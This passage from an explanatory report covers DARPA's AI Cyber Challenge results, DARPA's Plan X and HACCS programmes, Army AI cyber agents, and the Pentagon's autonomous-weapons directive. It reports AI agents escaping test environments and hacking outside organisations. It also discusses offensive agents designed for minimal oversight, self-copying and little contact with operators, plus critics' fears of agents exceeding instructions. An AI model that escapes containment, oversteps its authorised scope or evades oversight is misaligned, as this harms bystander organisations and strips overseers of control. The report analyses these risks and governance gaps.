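Finally, the system tests the patch. It rebuilds the program, runs the triggering input again and usually runs the project's own tests to see whether the patch broke anything else. If a check fails, the system sends the error message back to the model for another attempt. Some finalists ran further tests. The team Shellphish, for example, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to look for an incomplete repair.

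### The scoring rules

The organisers took real open-source projects and planted new flaws in them, so that the answers could not be in any language model's training data. Some challenges covered a whole project, while others covered a recent change to the code, as when a developer asks for a check before accepting new work. The systems also received 13 reports from conventional analysis tools, five of which were false alarms, and had to identify the ones that described real flaws.

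Points in the final reflected how much work a correct answer would save a developer, as Zhang, Park and colleagues explain in their systematic study, *SoK* (2026).

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Patch that fixes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Correct judgement on another tool's report | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

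Except for bundles, an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. The organisers also multiplied each team's points on a challenge by an accuracy factor, for which Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, gives the formula

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing. At 50% it lost about 6%, and at 40% about 13%. This gave teams room to experiment, but a volunteer who has to read every report would be far less tolerant of a tool that is wrong half the time.

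### Results of the final

The final ran for about 143 hours. The seven systems together found 54 planted flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal, the competing systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15.

DARPA has published two success rates for the final because it changed its count of the planted flaws. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, programme manager Andrew Carney gave the total as 70, of which the teams had found 77% and patched 61%. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the total to 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68%. The podcast of September 2025 still used 70. DARPA attributes the correction only to "further review". The missing seven may have been in five challenges that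 the organisers excluded from scoring because those challenges lacked the small test programs needed for fuzzing. The teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

The rise from 37% of flaws found in the semifinal to 86% in the final is a poor measure of a year's technical progress because the flaws were different, the finalists had larger budgets, and the organisers had changed the rules. In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if it had also triggered the flaw, which penalised systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them.

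The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, of which the teams had patched 11, all in Java software. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. Helen Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which helped report the findings to the affected projects, counts 27 in *Hack to the Future*. Engineers reproduced all 27, but some were not security problems by the projects' own standards. The developers of Apache POI, for example, warn users to expect errors of any kind when the software processes a document, so a file that merely causes an error does not count as a vulnerability. Google's automated testing service had already found another of the flaws.

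DARPA put the cost at about $152 for each successful task, meaning a triggering input, a patch, a judgement or a bundle. But the teams spent $359,000 in total, and the submission figures in the systematic study imply about 430 correct answers, excluding duplicates, or roughly $830 each. Language models alone cost $82,000, or about $190 per correct answer, so DARPA may have left out cloud computing or counted duplicates. These figures exclude the two years that the teams spent building their systems. Even so, the running costs were low for security work, where the reward for reporting a single flaw can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

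| Team | Score | Correct patches / submitted | Computing and model costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 31 / 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 19 / 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 20 / 63 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 14 / 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 / 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 3 / 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 / 3 | $7,800 |

### What decided the ranking

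Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, scored almost 80% more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then almost stopped scoring partway through, probably because a challenge based on Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, filled about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. The machine that assigned work in Lacrosse's system ran out of memory, and the system never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a submission bug, although it was second only to Team Atlanta in points for triggering flaws.

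Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because of the accuracy penalty. Theori had more points before the penalty, but lost 16.3 and finished 8.7 points behind. It had submitted patches for some suspected flaws without first triggering those flaws, a risk that Team Atlanta chose not to take.

A high score is therefore good evidence that a system worked, but a low score may reflect a full disk or a bad setting. Carney similarly said in the podcast that the scoreboard did not represent the teams' potential. The systematic study has its own conflicts of interest. Its authors include members of Team Atlanta and of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest, and ARPA-H helped to fund the study. But the authors do report Team Atlanta's failures, including a complete miss on the challenges based on Apache POI.

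To find out how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues ran standard tools on the same flaws in a laboratory. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C software but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated formats. A system that applied standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Language models helped most when a flaw lay in a recent code change or could be reached only by input in a complicated format. Six of the seven finalists each triggered between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed.

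The repairs were less reliable than the headline figures suggest. The researchers gave the inputs that triggered the flaws to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and to a simple patching program, then checked the resulting patches by hand. Between 38% and 46% of the patches that passed every automatic test were wrong. One stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The more accurate contest systems got 16% to 21% of their patches wrong, so a maintainer who accepted every patch that passed the tests would still have introduced errors.

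### Published code that few people could run

As a condition of taking the prize money and entering the final, teams had to agree to release their systems under a recognised open-source licence. All seven finalists complied within weeks of the final. In its accounts of the contest, DARPA mentions tools, prizes and partners, but no resulting change in regulation.

More than six months after the code's release, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven systems in *OSS-CRS* and found them "largely unusable" outside the teams that had built them. The teams had designed them for the contest's cloud environment, which the organisers had since shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Nobody could combine the best bug-finder from one system with the best patcher from another. Trail of Bits was an exception because it released a version for laptops. The licence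 condition covered the right to copy the code, but DARPA could also have asked for a version that ran on an ordinary computer.

Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, built a common platform called OSS-CRS to solve this problem. They moved the winning system onto it and found ten new flaws in eight projects. In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, took over hosting the platform (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). By then Team Atlanta had used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects. Maintainers later fixed nine of these flaws and confirmed eight more. Fuzzing Brain reported 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 of those flaws and fixed 36.

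These numbers show that maintainers accept the teams' findings, but there is much less evidence that maintainers run the systems themselves. Many are wary of AI-generated reports. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped offering rewards for reported flaws after unconfirmed AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Developers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google was sending them valid reports without patches. Specialists checked the AIxCC findings before passing them on, and the foundation plans to keep human review.

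DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million for teams that put their technology into software used in critical infrastructure. Each finalist could earn up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000. Carney said the money would go only to teams that could show they had deployed their technology, which the publication rule did not require.

### How newer models compare

General-purpose AI has since caught up with much of the contest's specialised engineering. In February 2026 researchers from Team Atlanta, the winning team, tested ten combinations of coding tools and language models on the 63 planted flaws (*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026). They used the tools' default settings and reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combinations repaired about 45 flaws correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code with a 2025 model. Even then, about a fifth of the patches that passed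 the automatic tests were wrong.

That is more flaws than any single team repaired in the final. But the researchers gave each agent the triggering input and the crash report, whereas the contest systems had to find the flaws first and handle many tasks at once. The experiment therefore shows progress only in patching. *Prism* (2026) describes a research system designed for repair that did better still. Its groups of AI agents worked together and fixed 77 of 92 AIxCC flaws.

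Results are lower when agents have to identify a vulnerability as well as repair it. In *SecProbe* (2026), a September test with 353 tasks, no combination of model and tool fully passed more than 30% of its runs. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 came first with 28%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 25%. Many of the failures were partial repairs, and average scores ranged from 51 to 76. The percentages are not comparable with AIxCC's because the tasks and marking differ. Developers have since released stronger models.

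### Do these tools favour defenders?

DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said that AIxCC's technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge". People usually argue that defenders need one because they have to protect every part of a system, while an attacker needs only one way in. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits believes that cheap automation can correct this imbalance, because a machine can check far more code than a human team.

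Attackers also need to find flaws, and an input that proves a flaw to a maintainer gives them a useful starting point. The organisers reduced this risk by asking only for evidence such as a crash. Turning a crash into control of a computer takes further work, which used to require rare skill. By May 2026, AI could do some of this work. In *ExploitGym* (2026), the two most successful models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, turned 157 and 120 real vulnerabilities into working attacks under controlled conditions. The other models tested managed fewer than 15 each.

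The organisers reply that a cyber reasoning system repairs flaws as well as finding them. Zhang and colleagues, writing with staff of Kudu Dynamics, compare such systems to Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, which helps developers fix problems before anyone exploits them. They acknowledge that someone could adapt the systems for attack, but judge the security benefits to be greater. The organisers reported the real flaws found in the final privately to maintainers, and withheld the details until a fix was out or 90 days had passed. The scoring also encouraged teams to work on repair, since a patch earned three times as many points as an input that triggered a flaw.

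Whether this reply succeeds depends on what happens after the patch. Suppose an attacker and a defender use the same tool and find the same flaw on the same day. Users are then exposed for roughly

P + R + I − A

where P is the time needed to write a patch, R the time for maintainers to review and release it, I the time for users to install it, and A the time the attacker needs to build a working attack. AIxCC brought P down to less than an hour in many cases. R and I still depend on people, and better models are reducing A. If review takes two weeks, installation takes a month and the attack takes three days, cutting P from a week to an hour shortens the exposure only from 48 days to 41.

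Errors also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker can see at once whether an attack works and discard it if it fails, but a defender cannot be sure that a patch is right just because it passes the tests. A bad patch may break a program for all its users. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs, then target anyone who has not installed it.

Defenders have the clearest advantage before software is released. A developer who checks each change before accepting it can remove a flaw before outsiders can find it. AIxCC's challenges based on recent code changes imitated this situation, and language models were especially useful in them. Defenders are in a weaker position with old software in equipment that owners seldom update, including many of the hospital devices that ARPA-H hopes to protect.

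Publishing the seven systems helped both defenders and attackers, but keeping them secret would have done little to stop a capable attacker. Commercial coding agents could soon do much of the same work, and a government can build its own tools. DARPA itself funds research on using AI agents for military hacking.

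## DARPA's cyber operations research and the rules for cyber weapons

DARPA has also paid for research on military operations in computer networks, including networks that US forces do not own. Plan X, announced in 2012, was a map-like display on which commanders could plan such operations. HACCS (Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems), launched in 2017, studied software agents that would enter hijacked computers and disable the malicious code without asking the owners. The US Army has since begun looking for AI agents that can defend its networks and attack those of adversaries.

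### Plan X and Project IKE

DARPA's Plan X gave commanders their first map-like display of a computer network, according to the U.S. Army's *X Marks the Spot*. Commanders on land could already see terrain, friendly units and targets on one map. Plan X would also help commanders coordinate cyber operations with artillery, intelligence and electronic warfare. *New Army cyber officers hack improvements into DARPA's 'Plan X'* (Lopez, 2015) put the programme's cost at $120 million over four years. In July 2015, two captains from Army Cyber Command spent a week helping to improve the software, so future users had a say in it long before the handover.

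In *What is the Plan X program?*, DARPA describes the aim as platforms to "plan for, conduct, and assess cyberwarfare" in much the same way as physical warfare. It adds that Plan X would not develop offensive technologies, and that national policymakers would decide how to use the results. The distinction between planning tools and offensive technologies is real, since a planning display does not break into anything. But a force that can plan and direct operations more easily can also carry out more of them, and the stated aim included conducting cyberwarfare as well as planning it.

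The handover of Plan X took longer than DARPA had intended, and the planned recipient changed. Budget cuts delayed the start. Programme manager Frank Pound hoped to have more than 300,000 users and to pass the system to the Pentagon and US Cyber Command in October 2017, according to DVIDS's *DARPA’s Plan X Uses New Technologies to ‘See’ Cyber Effects*. The Army later expected one of its own programme offices to take over, and U.S. Army Cyber Command's *Plan-X harnesses collaboration, innovation to build mission command system for cyberspace* describes officials studying the move as a possible model for other new technologies. In August 2019, *Air Force takes ownership of DARPA cyber warfare program* (Sirota, 2019) reported that Plan X was instead going to the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, under the name Project IKE. The contractor Two Six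 Labs received $95 million to develop it for wider use.

Besides displaying information, IKE would use AI to recommend courses of action for defensive operations, according to the president of Two Six Labs. In C4ISRNET's *Cyber warriors lack planning tools* (2019), a Pentagon spokesman described a broader purpose, saying that IKE would provide command and control for all of the Pentagon's cyber teams, support "cyber warfare strategies" and help to assess the damage from attacks. Software that recommends actions changes what human approval means, because the commander still decides but might consider only the options on the screen.

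The transition succeeded by DARPA's own standard. The Center for Public Integrity's *Twilight of the human hacker* reports that, on most days, IKE filled two of the three 20-foot screens in the operations centre that Cyber Command shares with the National Security Agency at Fort Meade, Maryland. Few other DARPA projects on AI and cyber security have reached their intended users so visibly. But C4ISRNET found that IKE disappeared from budget documents after fiscal year 2019, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much IKE cost after that or how often commanders follow its advice.

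### HACCS and the consent of bystanders

A botnet is a group of computers, phones or other devices that an attacker has infected and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Attackers use botnets to flood websites with traffic, hide where an intrusion comes from and spread propaganda. When an attacker uses a botnet against a country, most of the machines involved therefore belong to bystanders.

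Through HACCS, DARPA wanted software that would find infected devices, enter them and neutralise the malicious code. *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (Keromytis, 2017), a briefing to bidders, gave the goal as "safe, reliable, and effective" operations on the scale of the internet that would deny adversaries the use of neutral, or "gray", systems. DARPA's call for proposals also covered exploiting weaknesses in compromised networks to protect them, according to Defense One's *DARPA Wants Bots To Protect Us From Cyber Adversaries* (2017). The security company Packet Forensics received $1.2 million in August 2018 and later a $10 million order. By 2020 DARPA's Peter Highnam was reporting progress on "autonomous software agents", according to Janes, which described HACCS as a defence of US military networks.

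DARPA named safety and reliability as safeguards, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Packet Forensics pursues DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security* reports that it also named privacy. To meet them, an agent would have to pick the right device, remove only the malicious code and leave everything else working, without reading or copying the owner's data. These requirements are hard to meet at the scale DARPA had in mind. If agents cleaned a million devices and broke one in 10,000, they would break 100, and some of those might be in hospitals or factories.

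Defense One (2018) reported that DARPA planned to do this without the owners ever knowing. Asking permission was impractical because finding and contacting millions of people would take months, many would not answer, and a public warning would alert the attacker. But an owner who does not know about the operation cannot refuse it or report that it went wrong. A network administrator who notices the agent may also be unable to tell a friendly intruder from a hostile one. Earlier, however, DARPA's Steven Walker had described a national network defence system that would be voluntary, in Air University's *DARPA programs create defense systems for data networks*. He added that the same tools might also form a combat system for responding to attacks.

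Inside the United States, the police can seek a court's approval for such operations. Since December 2016, federal rules have allowed one judge to approve remote searches of botnet-infected computers in several judicial districts. In April 2021 the FBI removed malicious code from hundreds of hacked email servers under a court order, before telling many of their owners. A court can weigh the benefits against the risks and require the police to notify the owners afterwards.

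A US judge cannot give the same permission for a computer in Peru, but governments have still cleaned foreign machines. In 2019 French police took over a server in France that controlled the Retadup botnet and used it to disinfect more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. Those computers were already contacting the server for instructions, so the police did not have to break into each one, as HACCS agents would have had to.

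States disagree about whether accessing an infected router in another country without that country's consent would be illegal. In 2018 the British government said that international law contains no specific rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace, beyond the ban on intervening in its affairs. France said a year later that an intrusion into French systems could violate its sovereignty. International law also allows countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts in response to another state's wrongdoing, but only against the state responsible. The country where the router is located may have done nothing wrong. Its consent would be the safest legal basis, but asking for it takes time.

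In autumn 2020 Cyber Command temporarily disrupted TrickBot, a criminal botnet of at least a million computers, according to US officials quoted by *The Washington Post*. No public evidence connects that operation with HACCS, or shows that anyone has used HACCS agents against a real botnet.

### The Army's AI agents in 2026

The Army's defensive effort is Project Griffin. Its agents would monitor data from sensors across the Army's networks and respond to intruders faster than human analysts can. In October 2026 the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the pilot, worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*).

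The Army's August call for bids said administrators must be able to set "confidence thresholds" for the agents' different responses, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). They might let an agent disconnect a laptop only when it is 95% sure of an attack, and make it ask a person otherwise. The Army also wants a complete record of every action, an "undo" function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending high-level actions within seconds. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", and acknowledged that policy and legal questions remained.

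Army Cyber Command is also building its own agents. Its Task Force Lexington, set up in April 2026, trains them in an isolated test environment and then lets them work in the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that none had "strayed". He said the plan is to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" (DefenseScoop, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026).

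Eubank also said that all work was currently "human-in-the-loop", which usually means that a person approves each important action. The details in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) suggest a looser arrangement. Each team of agents checks in with a human team every day, but an agent can do a lot between check-ins. Eubank said that one had finished in two days what took a support officer six months. People also watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board then decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. The board belongs to the command that wants to use the agents, and its job includes both ethical compliance and "effective deployment", according to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*.

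The offensive programme has far looser public requirements. ECHOTRIBBLE would use AI agents to move through computer networks on their own and neutralise targets. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a document for contractors, obtained by Biddle, in which the Army describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the public website of the centre that runs the competition, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on systems cut off from other networks. In one example on the website, the tool copies itself to other devices.

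Companies submitted 65 proposals, and the Army picked one on 8 October without naming the bidder. The Army's slides had scheduled a prototype for about 23 November, six months after work was due to start. The Army had not yet awarded the contract in October, so six months of work would end in April 2027 at the earliest. Eubank's statement can therefore be true despite the requirement for minimal oversight, because it covers present work and ECHOTRIBBLE is still a plan.

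The Army could still decide what the agents attack and where by setting "predefined triggers", according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), which summarises Biddle's report. It would make those decisions before the mission, when nobody yet knows exactly what the agents will find. The same documents call for "self-directed behavior" and very little communication with the Army, to avoid detection. Project Griffin's safeguards would be hard to copy under those conditions, because a kill switch needs a connection to the agent and an undo function works best on systems that the Army manages itself.

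The critics Biddle interviewed worry most about agents that exceed their instructions. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, called a mandate to neutralise threats "incredibly dangerous", given how current systems are known to fail. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, was more concerned about how an agent might reach its goal. If an adversary had hidden its control system inside a US water utility, an agent pursuing it could shut the utility down. William Marcellino of the research organisation RAND said current AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. The Army did not answer Biddle's questions about preventing accidental damage.

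Several AI companies gave grounds for these fears in 2026, when they disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. In one case, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, called that incident a "reality check". He drew the opposite lesson to Krueger's, arguing that if agents can do this by accident, the Army must prepare for adversaries who do it on purpose.

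Speed is a good argument for autonomy in defence. If an attacker's agents can spread through a network in minutes, a defender who waits for approval may lose the network. Speed is a weaker argument for autonomy in attacks, which usually take long preparation and can wait for a commander's approval. A better argument is that an agent inside an isolated network may have no way to ask for permission, though such an agent also cannot receive an order to stop. The pressure to accept that risk seems to be growing. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had previewed a strategy emphasising offensive operations and AI.

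### Why the US rule on autonomous weapons leaves out cyber tools

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 does not apply to ECHOTRIBBLE's agents, although they would seem to fit its definition of an autonomous weapon system if they count as weapons. The directive defines such a system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) exempted autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". The 2023 revision kept the exemption and refers to "cyberspace capabilities".

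Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that the department did not think it necessary to add a cyber requirement because other policies already governed the development and use of cyber systems. The exemption is also practical. Cyber tools change quickly, and many do no more harm than blocking a connection, so it would be impractical for officials to hold a top-level review each time a programmer updated one.

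The drawback is that offensive cyber agents are exempt from the review that many autonomous weapons need, in which senior officials must approve the system before development and again before use. They are also exempt from the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The law of armed conflict still covers cyber attacks in war, and US law requires the Pentagon to report the results of legal reviews of cyber weapons to Congress every quarter and to give notice within 48 hours of using one. The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles also called for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These public rules do not specify which decisions a cyber agent may take alone, though classified orders on cyber operations may do so.

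In June 2026, Weaver reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026) on a presidential memorandum to speed up military AI. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, which was a chance to reconsider the exemption. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) proposes clearer definitions of target groups and of AI agents that help plan operations, but does not discuss cyber tools.

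### The UN's cyber norms

In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly endorsed them by consensus later that year. Three are restraints. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or harm another country's computer emergency teams. The other eight ask states to:

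- cooperate on security
- consider all relevant information before blaming someone for an incident
- help one another to prosecute criminal and terrorist use
- respect human rights, including privacy
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- respond to requests for help
- keep supply chains secure
- report software vulnerabilities responsibly

None of the eleven norms mentions autonomy or human control. They apply to states, so a government is as answerable for an agent as it is for a human hacker. But the norm on critical infrastructure covers intentional damage, and does not clearly cover accidental damage, which is the main danger of an autonomous agent. In Anderson's example, the Army would not have meant to shut down the water utility, so it could argue that it had kept to the norm.

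The norms fit HACCS somewhat better. If a botnet in one country attacks another country's critical infrastructure, the first country should respond to appropriate requests from the victim to act. Guidance that UN experts agreed in 2021 also recommends notifying the state from which the malicious activity comes. HACCS would have bypassed this process. The norms do not expressly forbid that, and they don't cover cases where the other government is too slow or is itself behind the attack.

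From 2021 to July 2025, all UN members could discuss these questions in an open-ended working group. Its final report, adopted by consensus, reaffirmed the eleven norms and created a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. The working group discussed mainly how AI could make malicious cyber activity faster and more effective, and it did not agree on a norm for states' own autonomous agents. The Global Mechanism meets yearly and has two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping countries build their defences. Members could raise autonomous agents in the first group, but any decision needs consensus. The separate UN talks on autonomous weapons concentrate on lethal systems, so a cyber agent that disables computers can fall outside both sets of negotiations.

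### Whether DARPA's framing changed any rule

DARPA described Plan X as a planning tool and HACCS as a safe and precise way to protect networks. Neither description has visibly affected the UN norms or the Pentagon directive, and the dates rule out much of the possible influence. The Pentagon issued the directive, including its cyber exemption, in November 2012. DARPA had announced Plan X that year, but the programme was still far from producing results. The UN experts agreed their norms two years before HACCS began. When the Pentagon kept the exemption in 2023, Horowitz cited other policies but no research.

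Similar wording would also be weak evidence of influence. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out the country's offensive cyber operations, said its work should be accountable, precise and calibrated. That resembles DARPA's promise of safe and reliable agents. But the law of armed conflict has long required attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to limit accidental harm, so both organisations could have chosen such language independently.

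DARPA has had a clearer effect on practice. Plan X led to a system that Cyber Command used in its operations centre. HACCS explored agents that move through other people's networks and neutralise what they find, and the Army now wants something similar for attack. No public document shows that ECHOTRIBBLE grew out of HACCS. If it did, the emphasis has shifted from safety and reliability, which came first in DARPA's goal for HACCS, to the minimal oversight stressed in the Army's published requirements.

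HACCS could still help the diplomats and Pentagon lawyers who write rules for cyber weapons if DARPA released the program's safety results. They have little public evidence on how often an autonomous agent enters the wrong computer or breaks the one it is meant to repair. With those error rates, they could set a limit on accidental harm and require a test before anyone uses such an agent outside their own network.

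## Directive 3000.09: the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's main rule on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It sets requirements for designing and testing weapons that act on their own and requires senior officials to approve some of them, but it does not ban any type of weapon. A directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite this one within 90 days.

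### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. A weapon that can select and attack its own targets after activation is autonomous, even if someone is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, rank them, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target.

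Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on what an operator can select. If "every tank of this model in the province" counted as a selection, almost any weapon would qualify. The 2023 revision defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes and models. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this the revision's most significant clarification.

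### What "human judgment" requires

Both versions require that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that the phrase refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a person does not have to approve each attack. A commander who studies an area, decides that the conditions are right and launches an autonomous weapon has exercised judgement, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon hits it. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

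The directive does not define "appropriate". This flexibility has some advantages, because a ship under missile attack has seconds to react, while a strike on a building can wait for a lawyer's review. Any single rule would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But without a definition, it is rarely possible to show that officials have broken the standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons. US diplomats have nevertheless made the phrase central to their position in UN talks.

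The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Operators need training, a display they can understand and a clear way to switch the weapon's functions on and off.

### Testing and approval

Testing must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their tactics in response. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and vulnerability to hacking, and test again after significant software changes. The armed services must also design AI to withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing", the problem that GARD and SABER study.

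The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for developers to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees DARPA, is responsible for having minimum thresholds of risk and reliability drawn up.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the research under secretary at the first stage and the acquisition under secretary at the second. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

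- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

These weapons still have to meet the directive's design and testing requirements. The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons.

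### One drone's route through the process

Suppose a company offers the Army a drone that searches a 10-by-10-kilometre square for up to 40 minutes. In the first version, an operator watches the video, marks one column of tanks and lets the drone complete the attack. This version is semi-autonomous, so it needs testing but no senior review.

The company then adds a second mode. If the drone loses contact with the operator, it attacks any armoured vehicle it recognises, so in this mode the drone selects the target. A weapon with both kinds of mode needs a senior review. The other exemptions do not apply, because the drone attacks vehicles instead of defending something, and it carries explosives.

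Before formal development, the three officials check whether the design leaves room for human judgement. They might ask how a commander will know what else is moving in the square, whether the drone stops after 40 minutes, and what it does when it detects a bus. They also require a test plan, a plan for following the Pentagon's AI ethical principles and a preliminary legal review.

Testers then try the drone against jamming, decoys and camouflage, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Suppose it attacks a tractor in two of 200 trial runs. Because the directive does not settle whether 1% is acceptable, the officials have to decide, considering how serious such a mistake would be and where the Army plans to use the drone.

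At the second review, the officials check the test results, the operators' training and the final legal review, and make sure that someone will monitor the drone in service. If the Army later wants the drone to hunt missile launchers in a city, the targets and surroundings will be substantially different, so it will have to go through both reviews again.

In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The law of war and the testing requirements in other parts of the directive still apply.

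Outsiders do not know how many weapons have gone through the senior review. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have done so. A Pentagon spokesperson later told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

### What changed in 2023

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
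|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Purpose of testing | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from review | Only those located with the people they protect | Also those connected by a network and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No guidance on which changes need a new review | New review after substantial changes to algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures |
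| Who can request a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |
| Understanding the technology | No requirement | Technology and data must be transparent, auditable and explainable |

Scharre's comparison shows that the revision tightened some requirements and relaxed others. The limit on area rules out weapons that roam without bounds, and the rule on modifications stops developers from using an old approval for a very different weapon. But the Pentagon can now put a supervised defensive weapon on an uncrewed ship without special approval, even if nobody is nearby to shut it down by hand. Scharre also points out that acquisition officials must now record why a weapon does not need a senior review. Before 2023, the buying process did not require them to consider whether it needed one.

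Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office managed the revision, did not consider it a major policy change, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). Human Rights Watch, a critic of the directive, also found no radical change. The revision made the review process easier to follow by adding a flow chart and a working group that advises developers on whether their weapon needs review. According to Breaking Defense, several experts thought this would help developers who had been unsure whether the Pentagon would let them build autonomous weapons at all.

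### The part that research bodies played

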